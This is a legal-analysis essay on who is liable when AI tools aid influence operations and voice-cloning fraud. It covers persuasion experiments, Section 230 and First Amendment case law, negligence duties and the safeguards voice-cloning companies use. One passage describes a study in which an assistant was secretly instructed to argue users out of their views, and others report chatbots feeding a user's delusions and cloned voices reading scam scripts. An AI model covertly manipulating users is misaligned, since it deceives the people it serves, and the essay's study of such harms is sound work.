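The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also generated batches of social media comments, which almost nobody liked or answered. OpenAI grades such campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. OpenAI put the Russian operation at level 5, the Iranian articles at 4 and the comments at 2. However, people may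 read a planted article without believing it, so these levels don't show that anyone was persuaded.

OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. That conclusion would greatly help a developer argue that its model was not a factual cause of the injury. OpenAI has an interest in the answer and sees only what people do with its own models, but the details support its conclusion. It thinks one of the groups may be connected to Wagner-linked Russian operators, who were running such campaigns before ChatGPT existed. A plaintiff has a stronger argument about the Iranian articles, because ChatGPT polished their English and editors might have rejected clumsier versions.

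Experiments give a clearer answer on whether AI can persuade, though under artificial conditions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. The most effective instructions, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Where Hackenburg and colleagues rechecked opinions a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 experiment, found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

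It is less clear whether human writers would have done as well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had participants chat about British policy with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders ranged from 132 ordinary crowd workers to elite debaters with coaching, preparation time and large cash incentives. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. This would help a plaintiff whose case involves long conversations, but an operation that mostly posts articles and comments makes little use of an advantage in conversation.

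A developer could also argue that its model was replaceable. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model and trained a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. An operator turned away by one company can therefore get similar results from a free open-weight model.

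All these experiments put people into a conversation they might never have chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A control group used the normal assistant. The third group did too, but finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

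Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from one open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimated that hidden persuasion would shift the vote on a hypothetical ballot measure by 1 percentage point and open conversation by 21, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One reason for the small effect is that the assistant never mentioned basic income to 40% of the hidden-persuasion group, even with added features meant to bring the subject up. But people who did hear the arguments moved only slightly, and the hidden-persuasion group rated the assistant as more biased than the control group did.

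An outside operator would presumably find persuasion harder still, because it can't rewrite the instructions of a chatbot that people already use. The experiment is limited evidence for a court, since the participants knew they were in a study and the hidden arguments were deliberately mild. Still, it is a good reason not to use effects measured in survey conversations to estimate what a real campaign did.

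Even the large effect might not be enough to prove that a conversation changed a particular person's mind. Suppose 30% of people would have supported a policy anyway, and a persuasive conversation raises this to 51%. Of every 51 supporters, 30 would have supported it without the conversation, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them is 21 in 51, or about 41%. With a 1-point shift, the chance drops to about 3%. Courts have reasoned this way in suits over drugs and chemicals, where some ask for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk.

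A losing candidate would need to show only that the operation moved more votes than the margin. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a 1-point shift could do that in a close race, but their estimate ranges from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. With a range that wide, it would be hard for a jury to decide who would have won without the operation.

False instructions are easier to connect to a result than arguments are. A voter who stayed home because a voice like the president's told her to can say so, just as the retiree can say why she paid, and the company's logs may show which tool made the recording. The voter could probably prove factual cause against Kramer, and perhaps against a careless voice company if a block on presidents' voices would have stopped him. But negligence law doesn't recognise her injury. The retiree can prove exactly how much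 she lost, and her case against the app depends on whether her state's courts allow claims for purely financial loss and whether a jury believes she paid because of the voice.

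## Whether Section 230 or the First Amendment bars the claim

Even in a state that lets the retiree sue for lost money, a company may be able to end her case early by relying on Section 230. Whether it can depends on who supplied the deceptive content. The First Amendment is a separate defence that depends on the kind of falsehood, and it matters mainly when the lie is political.

### What Section 230 covers

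Congress passed Section 230 largely because of a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, an early online service. The court ruled that Prodigy was the publisher of an anonymous post accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been in a safer position, so the ruling discouraged moderation.

Under Section 230(c)(1) (official text on govinfo), courts may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information. The words "in part" mean that one message can have several providers. A company that helped create a scam advertisement can't use Section 230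 just because the scammer created most of it.

Courts have turned this text into a three-part test, which Meta's *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) applies to scam advertisements on Facebook. A defendant is immune if all of these are true:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website that gives many people access to its servers.
2. Somebody else provided the information that the plaintiff complains about.
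3. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

Courts decide whether a claim treats a company as a publisher by asking what the company would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to screen, remove or edit other people's posts, the claim usually fails, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Courts decide who provided the information by asking whether the company materially contributed to what made it unlawful. The standard example is a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a housing site that made its users state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had no immunity for those questions, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The site was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box.

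A platform keeps its Section 230 immunity even after it learns of the content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads, received death threats. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but the Fourth Circuit held AOL immune. His position was much like Kathy Sullivan's in New Hampshire, except that his number reached the public through a message board instead of the phone network.

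One of Section 230's exceptions is for intellectual property law, and courts disagree about whether it covers state law. In 2021 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let the newsreader Karen Hepp sue Facebook under Pennsylvania law over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, because it treated her claim as an intellectual property claim. The Ninth Circuit limits the exception to federal intellectual property law. A candidate whose likeness appears in a fake video might therefore have a claim against the platform in Philadelphia that a court in San Francisco would dismiss.

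Section 230 would not protect the retiree's bank, because she complains that it transferred money out of her account, and making a transfer isn't publishing anyone's words.

### Platforms that host or recommend a fake

Hosting is the easiest case. If a user uploads a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe and she sues the platform for defamation, Section 230 bars the claim because the user provided the video and the claim treats the platform as its publisher. The platform is immune even if it left the video up after she reported it.

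Plaintiffs have therefore concentrated on recommendation, arguing that a platform does something of its own when it shows people posts they never asked for. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and their families, alleged that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's posts to sympathetic users and suggested like-minded people as friends. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled for Facebook. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to put material and whom to show it to. It found that using an algorithm to do so did not make Facebook a developer of the posts, since the algorithm matched content to users' interests whatever that content was. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented on this point, arguing that a friend suggestion was Facebook's own message, so a claim based on it did not treat Facebook as the publisher of anyone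 else's.

Five years later the Third Circuit took a view closer to his in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok had put a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out, in the feed of a ten-year-old, Nylah Anderson. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar claims based on the recommendation. It relied on the Supreme Court's statement two months earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, that a platform's choices about which posts to display, and in what order, can be its own expression. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by another.

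The weakness in this argument is that a message can be one person's words and another's editorial choice. A newspaper expresses something when it picks which letters to print, but picking letters is also what a publisher does. *Moody* also left open whether the First Amendment covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Still, *Anderson* binds federal courts in three states, and a victim there has a real argument against a platform that promoted a scammer's video to her, though a weaker one if she had searched for it.

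The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, sided with the platforms in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff's father was one of nine people whom Dylann Roof murdered at a Black church in Charleston in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised Roof by feeding him racist material because such material kept people on the site. The court held that arranging and distributing other people's posts is publishing, even when a company does it for profit. It rejected her separate claim that Facebook had recommended extremist groups to Roof because, even if those recommendations were Facebook's own speech, the complaint did not plausibly allege that they had caused the shooting. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court dismissed a similar suit over a racist shooting in Buffalo.

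A ruling in April 2026 comes closer to political disinformation. Myanmar's military had used Facebook for covert propaganda against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during its campaign of mass killing. Two Rohingya women claimed that Facebook's algorithms had contributed to the attacks on their villages, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked their suit. Curley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Finds Section 230 Blocks Meta Genocide Claims* that the court said its own precedents required this. Goldman (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* that the judges openly doubted the statute. But only a larger panel of the same court, the Supreme Court or Congress can change the rule. Until then, most federal courts are unlikely to hold a platform liable for spreading an influence operation if users wrote all the content.

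Plaintiffs may be able to avoid Section 230 by challenging a product's design, as in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their parents alleged that Snap had negligently designed an app that rewarded people for posting and let them record how fast they were going. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Snap had built the filter itself and could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe product without changing or removing anything users posted.

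Claims over platform design had considerable success in 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for designing platforms that harm young people and awarded $6 million, and in June the judge rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The highest court in Massachusetts also refused to apply the statute to the state's suit over Instagram's design. These plaintiffs object to features that make an app hard to put down, regardless of the content. Someone deceived by a fake video has a harder case to make, because the video's content caused the harm.

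### Advertising systems that help write the scam

Advertisers pay platforms to spread their messages, and the platforms now offer AI tools that rewrite them. Courts have therefore used suits over scam advertisements to examine most closely how much help makes a platform an author of the message rather than only its carrier.

In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), people who had lost money to scam advertisements alleged that Meta sought out Chinese advertisers while knowing that about 30% of them broke its rules (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Ninth Circuit Does More Damage to Section 230*). The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim but not their claim for breach of contract, because a duty that comes from a promise does not depend on being a publisher. Plaintiffs must still identify such a promise. In September 2026, Meta argued to the same court, in a suit by victims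 of fake advertisements, that its terms of service do not promise to keep users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). The retiree has no contract claim against the voice app because she never agreed to its terms.

In *Forrest v. Meta*, Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over Facebook advertisements that showed him endorsing cryptocurrency scams. Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) summarises his argument that Meta had known about the scams since 2019 and that its advertising tools, some of them using AI, helped to create and target them. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss the case. Meta could have contributed enough to lose its immunity by optimising how an advertisement looked so that more people would respond to it. Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian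 Billionaire Forrest's U.S. Lawsuit* (2024) reports that Forrest could also try to prove that Meta itself had misused his name and face, since he alleged that it earned more from advertisements that included them.

To win, Forrest has to show what Meta's tools did to each advertisement, but Meta failed to keep much of the data that would show this. In August 2026 Pitts found that this failure was grossly negligent, though not deliberate. Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) reports that Pitts will tell the jury to assume that Meta's tools took part in creating any scam advertisement with missing records. Meta also can't argue that Forrest needed its data to prove his case. The immunity question is still undecided, and B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026) reports that Pitts was expected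 to hear Meta's argument on it by the end of the year.

Judge Richard Seeborg drew the line more clearly in two rulings on March 24, 2026, in the same federal district. Both involved pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares at the inflated price. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs had seen Facebook and Instagram ads for investment groups. In one ad, Kevin O'Leary, a businessman known from the television show *Shark Tank*, appears to promote a private group that shares stock tips, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates more text, images and video to go with an advertiser's message.

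Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from these allegations. The tool would not have produced the false statements without the scammers' input, he wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented because no court in the Ninth Circuit had previously let a claim proceed on the theory that a platform had created an unlawful advertisement that someone else generated with its AI tool. Under this 2026 ruling, Section 230 may not cover what a model writes, but Seeborg was deciding only whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for the claim to proceed.

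The plaintiffs in the companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, were financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated. They argued that Meta had amplified the advertisements but did not allege that its AI had written them. Seeborg dismissed their case, reasoning that tools for spreading any advertisement to likely viewers are neutral and that the scammers alone had chosen to lie. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that at a hearing in August he called Meta's arguments for ending the case "very compelling".

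The *Bouck* plaintiffs soon lost anyway. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars most state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying nationally traded securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write the advertisements, the suit was about its own false statements to investors. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case in June, and another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason in July. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) calls this a familiar "switcheroo" in the Ninth Circuit, where the theory that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 then defeats the rest of the case. The retiree would not face this obstacle, because she bought no securities.

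The Consumer Federation of America tried a different approach in April 2026, suing Meta in the District of Columbia's local court under a consumer-protection statute for allegedly misleading users about how well it fights scams. *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page by Tech Justice Law, which represents the group, describes the main allegations that Meta charged higher prices to advertisers it had identified as probably fraudulent and kept running their advertisements, and that it limited what its enforcement staff could do when removing scams would cost too much revenue.

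In June, Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that Facebook users have agreed to sue only in California, and that its statements did not promise perfect enforcement. On Section 230, it argued that a court could tell whether it had misled anyone about fighting scams only by examining which advertisements it removed, and that choosing which ones to remove is a publisher's decision. The federation replied in July that Section 230 does not give Meta the "sweeping immunity" it wants, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). The motion appears to be undecided.

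The federation has the better reading of the text, because the statements about safety came from Meta itself, not from another information content provider. But several courts have accepted Meta's argument in similar cases. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* reports that one of them, in Maryland, dismissed a suit over fraudulent advertisements in October 2025, and that the same judge ruled for Meta again when the plaintiff sued over scam property advertisements.

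Rhode Island's suit, filed in October 2026, combines the theories, alleging that Meta both profited from scam advertisements and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). After *Bouck*, any lawyer drafting such a complaint has good reason to look for evidence that the platform's AI wrote some of the ad text.

In August 2026 Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a company that loses on Section 230 at this stage cannot appeal until the case ends. The digital-rights lawyer Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that platforms large and small will face long and costly suits over what users say. Long suits also push companies to settle, which helps fraud victims whose claims survive the first motion.

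### Text and voices that a model generates

If a chatbot writes a letter from a fake charity at a user's request, the obvious reading of Section 230 is that the developer is at least partly responsible for creating the letter. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, takes this view of AI systems, according to Reason. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond what the statute protects, though this was a tentative remark, not a ruling.

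The argument for immunity is that a model rearranges information provided by others, because people wrote its training text and the user wrote the prompt. Section 230 also covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a model summarising a web page. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this "remix" argument should fail where the false information did not exist anywhere before the chatbot produced it. That is right for an invented accusation, and it covers most material in influence operations, because operators usually want newly invented content, such as a fake leaked document. The argument for immunity is much stronger when a model translates or corrects a text that the user wrote, as ChatGPT did with the Iranian operators' articles.

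Developers have rarely invoked Section 230 in court. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, notes that Character.AI, which offers chatbots that imitate fictional characters, did not invoke it when a bereaved mother sued the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Developers may fear a loss that would bind them in later cases. Invoking the statute is also hard to reconcile with a free-speech defence, because a company would have to argue both that the output is somebody else's information and that it is protected expression the company helps to produce.

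OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia state court in May 2025 without needing Section 230. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked, realised it was wrong and published nothing. The judge gave three reasons for the ruling. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and the signs that the output was wrong. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage. The first reason would not help a developer much in a fraud case, because the victim of a scam doesn't see the developer's warnings or know that a model wrote the message.

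*Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company and Google, and both argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and users' right to receive it. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Futurism reports that she wrote that the companies "fail to articulate" why "words strung together by an LLM", or large language model, "are speech". She was not prepared to hold that the output was speech at that early stage, so the companies could raise the point again. She also allowed product liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

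Courts were still cautious about these questions in the summer of 2026. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false statements its AI had made about him, alleging that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into its model. In July the judge said it was too early to dismiss that possibility but put off deciding the newest legal issues, according to Claims Journal (2026). A regional court in Munich was more direct, classing the AI summaries above Google's search results as Google's own content. It granted a temporary injunction against Google because the summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, Techdirt reported in July. The ruling does not bind American courts, and the Munich court did not have to consider Section 230. But its reasoning, that a summary is a new statement if it draws connections found in none of its sources, would fit the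 American definition of a content provider quite well.

The voice app in the retiree's case is harder to classify than a chatbot. The caller typed the words and uploaded the grandchild's voice, so the app's owner can argue that the app only converted his content, as a printer does. The retiree can answer that the app supplied what made the call false, the cloned voice that hid a stranger asking for bail money. Her argument looks stronger under the material-contribution test, though a judge who reasoned as Seeborg did in *Suddeth* could say that the app clones any voice for any customer and that only the caller chose to impersonate someone.

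She could also rely on *Lemmon*. She complains that the app did not require proof of the speaker's consent, which it could have done without reviewing any scripts. The owner would argue that this is a disguised claim about what the caller said, and some courts have been receptive to such objections.

The developer that licensed the model may not be providing an interactive computer service if the app's owner runs the model on its own servers. The same may be true of a company that publishes open weights when a scammer runs the model on a private machine. Each could argue that it counts as a software provider under the statute. But the further a company is from the service that people use, the less it resembles the message boards that Congress had in mind.

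The argument that a model produces its developer's own content helps victims in claims against developers, and against deployers whose tools write the text. It does not help them against a separate platform that hosts the result, because the developer and the scammer are both third parties to that platform. Meta is exposed in a way that an independent platform is not, since it owns both the advertising tool that writes the text and the site that displays it.

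### False speech and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using the power of the state. The most important case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely announced at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. The government prosecuted him under a statute that made this lie a crime, and the Supreme Court struck the statute down six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of the six, rejected the idea that false statements as a class have no protection. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but thought a narrower law, aimed at lies likely to cause specific harm, could survive.

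Both opinions left fraud unprotected. Kennedy wrote that the government may restrict false claims made "to effect a fraud or secure moneys", and the retiree's caller did both. The Court had already unanimously allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers who kept 85% of donations after telling donors that much of the money would go to Vietnam veterans. The caller therefore has no First Amendment defence, and the company behind the voice app would struggle to base one on his false statements.

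Political lies are much better protected from liability. *Kohls v. Bonta* concerned two 2024 California laws on deceptive election content. One let people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly spread materially deceptive content about a candidate, such as a realistic deepfake, in the months around an election. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content. Christopher Kohls had posted a parody campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris described herself as a diversity hire. He sued the state, as did the satirical site the Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble.

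Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. It targeted speech because of its content, so California had to show that no less restrictive approach would work, and Mendez thought that more speech and existing claims such as defamation would. The law covered material that was likely to harm a candidate's prospects, even if it caused no harm. It exempted parody only if it carried a label, in lettering so large that it would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. Mendez held that Section 230 overrode the law on platforms because that law made them liable for failing to remove what users had posted, so he did not need to decide whether it violated the Constitution.

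These rulings make it hard to hold a developer liable for political persuasion. If a state cannot punish a person who knowingly spreads a deceptive video of a candidate, a court is unlikely to let a jury award damages against a developer that did not know its model had generated the video.

In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), however, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that a state may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A cloned voice giving the wrong polling date clearly fits that description. Kramer's message is a closer case, because telling people to save their vote for November mixes a false suggestion about the rules with political advice.

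Even where the user's speech has no protection, the First Amendment may limit a negligence claim against a company that unknowingly helped the user. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld a jury's award against the magazine *Soldier of Fortune* over a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. The court allowed liability for negligence only because the danger was plain from the advertisement itself, so the magazine did not have to investigate every advertiser. By that standard, a developer whose model wrote a message telling Democrats to vote on Wednesday, when the election is on Tuesday, would be at serious risk of liability. But a developer whose model wrote a harmless-sounding phone plea from a grandchild would have a reasonable defence, because the words alone would not have shown that the caller was lying.

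## What care developers, deployers and users owe

The magazine in the *Soldier of Fortune* case lost because anyone who read the advertisement could see the danger. The retiree has to ask more of the voice app and its developer, because the caller's script could have passed for a scene from a play. She has to argue that the companies should have checked for misuse by requiring proof of consent before anyone cloned a voice. To succeed, she needs a judge to accept that they owed her a duty to guard against a stranger's crime, and a jury to find that they took too little care.

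### When a company must guard against a stranger's crime

People generally have no legal duty to prevent other people's crimes. Someone who overhears two strangers planning a burglary can walk away without warning the owner, even if a phone call would be easy. Courts have made exceptions, and four of them could apply to AI companies.

One exception is a special relationship, either with the victim, as a landlord has with tenants, or with the wrongdoer, as a jailer has with prisoners. The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976). A patient told a University of California psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. The retiree has no relationship with the app's owner or the developer. The app's owner could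 close the caller's account, but it has far less control over the caller than a jailer has over a prisoner.

A better argument for her is that the app raised the risk. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), an online information broker had sold a man the workplace address of Amy Boyer, a woman he was obsessed with. He drove there and killed her. Boyer had never dealt with the broker, but the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a business selling personal information must take reasonable care towards the person it concerns, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. The voice app also sold a stranger something that made a crime against a third person easier.

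Courts have disagreed about cases closer to hers, in which a bank carelessly issues a credit card to an impostor. South Carolina's supreme court held in *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003) that banks owe no duty to an identity-theft victim who isn't their customer, because the connection between them is too remote. In *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007), a federal judge in Tennessee let such a claim proceed, reasoning that the harm was foreseeable and the bank could have prevented it. The judge in the retiree's case would face much the same choice.

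Knowledge of a particular danger can also create a duty, though usually only when the defendant acts with that knowledge. The person who overhears the burglars is not liable, but someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend can be. A pending suit applies this idea to ChatGPT. The plaintiff, suing as Doe, says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse about a user whose delusions the chatbot was feeding. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she alleges the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Prosecutors later charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

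The retiree could make a similar claim if an earlier victim had reported her caller to the company behind the voice app and the company had left his account open. On these facts she can't, because the company knew only that some customers would misuse the app.

Choi adds that a company can take on a duty voluntarily. A voice company that publicly promises to screen out impostors might then have to do so carefully. But courts usually ask whether the victim relied on the promise or whether the promise left her worse off, and the retiree had never heard of the app.

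### Weighing the cost of a precaution

If there is a duty, the next question is how much care would have been enough. The most famous answer comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner must take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

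B < P × L

In an example with invented numbers, customers of a voice app clone 500,000 voices a year. A consent check would cost $2 a voice, counting staff time and the sales lost when honest customers give up, so the burden is $1 million a year. Without the check, one cloned voice in 10,000 is used in a successful fraud, and the average victim loses $40,000, close to the average AI-related loss reported to the FBI in 2025. That makes 50 frauds and $2 million in losses a year.

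The right comparison is between the check's cost and the losses it would prevent, because determined scammers will get round it. If a $1 million check stops 60% of the frauds, it prevents $1.2 million in losses, and leaving it out is careless. If it stops only 40%, it prevents $800,000, and the app's owner can reasonably do without it. The case could therefore depend on expert evidence about how easily a scammer can fool the check.

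The retiree's lawyer can also choose which precaution to argue for. Suppose one customer in five uploads a recording and the rest speak into a microphone. Scammers mostly need to upload, because they are copying someone else's voice. Checking uploads alone would cost $200,000 and would be worthwhile if it prevented at least six of the 50 frauds. Some scammers would switch to playing the recording into the microphone, but probably not all.

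The burden includes inconvenience to people with good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may want a voice made from old recordings but can't read a consent statement aloud. A sensible app would need another way to check such customers, which adds to the cost.

Jurors seldom see the formula. Judges tell them to ask what a reasonable person would have done, and lawyers argue about risk and cost in ordinary language. The formula also handles political deception badly, because a jury has no figure for L, the loss to a voter whom a cloned voice persuades to stay home.

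### What voice-cloning companies do in practice

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six companies' voice-cloning tools in March 2025. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the companies (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), these four let testers clone a colleague's voice from existing audio once they had ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the legal right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI had somewhat better but imperfect protection. Descript made testers record a consent statement, which Consumer Reports thought a user could easily get round.

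This evidence shows that stronger checks were practical, because two competitors already had them, but also that weak checks were normal in the industry. Following industry custom is a poor defence under the usual standard of reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that tugboat owners should have carried radios to hear storm warnings, though most of the industry did without them.

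Choi suggests that the customary care standard, which courts apply to doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better. Under that standard, a doctor who follows an established school of practice is not liable even if other doctors strongly disagree. Choi's reason is that AI practices change quickly and experts have not settled on the right ones, though he would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices. An app whose only consent check is a tick-box would have a fair chance of avoiding liability. But the standard seems wrong for consent checks. Courts defer to doctors because jurors can't easily judge medicine, whereas jurors can understand that ticking a box does not prove consent.

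Consumer Reports urged companies to add a technical way of confirming the speaker's consent. More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America worked with law students at UCLA to prepare a complaint against Speechify, one of the companies Consumer Reports had examined, for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. The *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July 27, alleges that anyone can open an account with just an email address and that a plan with voice cloning costs $19 a month, billed annually. A customer needs between five and 60 seconds of audio to clone a voice.

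The federation mainly alleges that Speechify's safeguard does nothing. Speechify asks customers to read a script aloud, apparently to ensure that they clone only their own voices, but the federation says that the software accepts a recording of any words and that customers can skip the step by uploading a file. After that, they only have to tick a box. The testers then typed in well-known scam scripts, and Speechify's voices read them all, including one in which a weeping grandchild asked for $5,000 bail by bank transfer and begged her grandmother not to tell her parents. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the New Hampshire message.

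If the allegations are accurate, Speechify would struggle to defend itself under Hand's formula. It already asks for a script, so the only extra burden is comparing the recording with that script, which speech-recognition software does cheaply. Asking for the script also suggests that the company knew why consent mattered. But this is one side's account. Outside testers can't see whether Speechify looks for suspicious accounts after they sign up, and their tests don't establish that a scammer has used the product, only that one could.

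A regulator would not need to establish a duty to any particular victim. The federation relies on consumer-protection law, which treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. This test resembles Hand's formula and fits the retiree's situation well, since she couldn't have avoided a tool she had never heard of. An enforcement action might win penalties or better safeguards without returning her $200,000.

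### What each party could reasonably do

The deployer deals with the user, so it can take the most obvious precautions. It can match the voice in a live consent statement to the voice in the uploaded recording. It can also limit how many voices a new account may clone and refuse to copy prominent politicians. Logs of who made each recording help police find the user and let the company close his account before the next fraud, though they will not stop the first. They would also establish which tool made the voice.

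A developer that sells access to its model has less control over any single recording but more over the whole system. Before release, it can test how convincingly the model imitates a real person and how easily someone can defeat its refusals. Afterwards, it can watch for patterns, such as one account producing the same plea in dozens of voices, and ban the people responsible. It should also check its business customers. In the retiree's case, an employee of the developer could have signed up for the app, cloned a colleague's voice and discovered within minutes that nobody asked for consent. Skipping a check that takes so little effort is hard to excuse, although the retiree must still prove that it would have prevented her loss.

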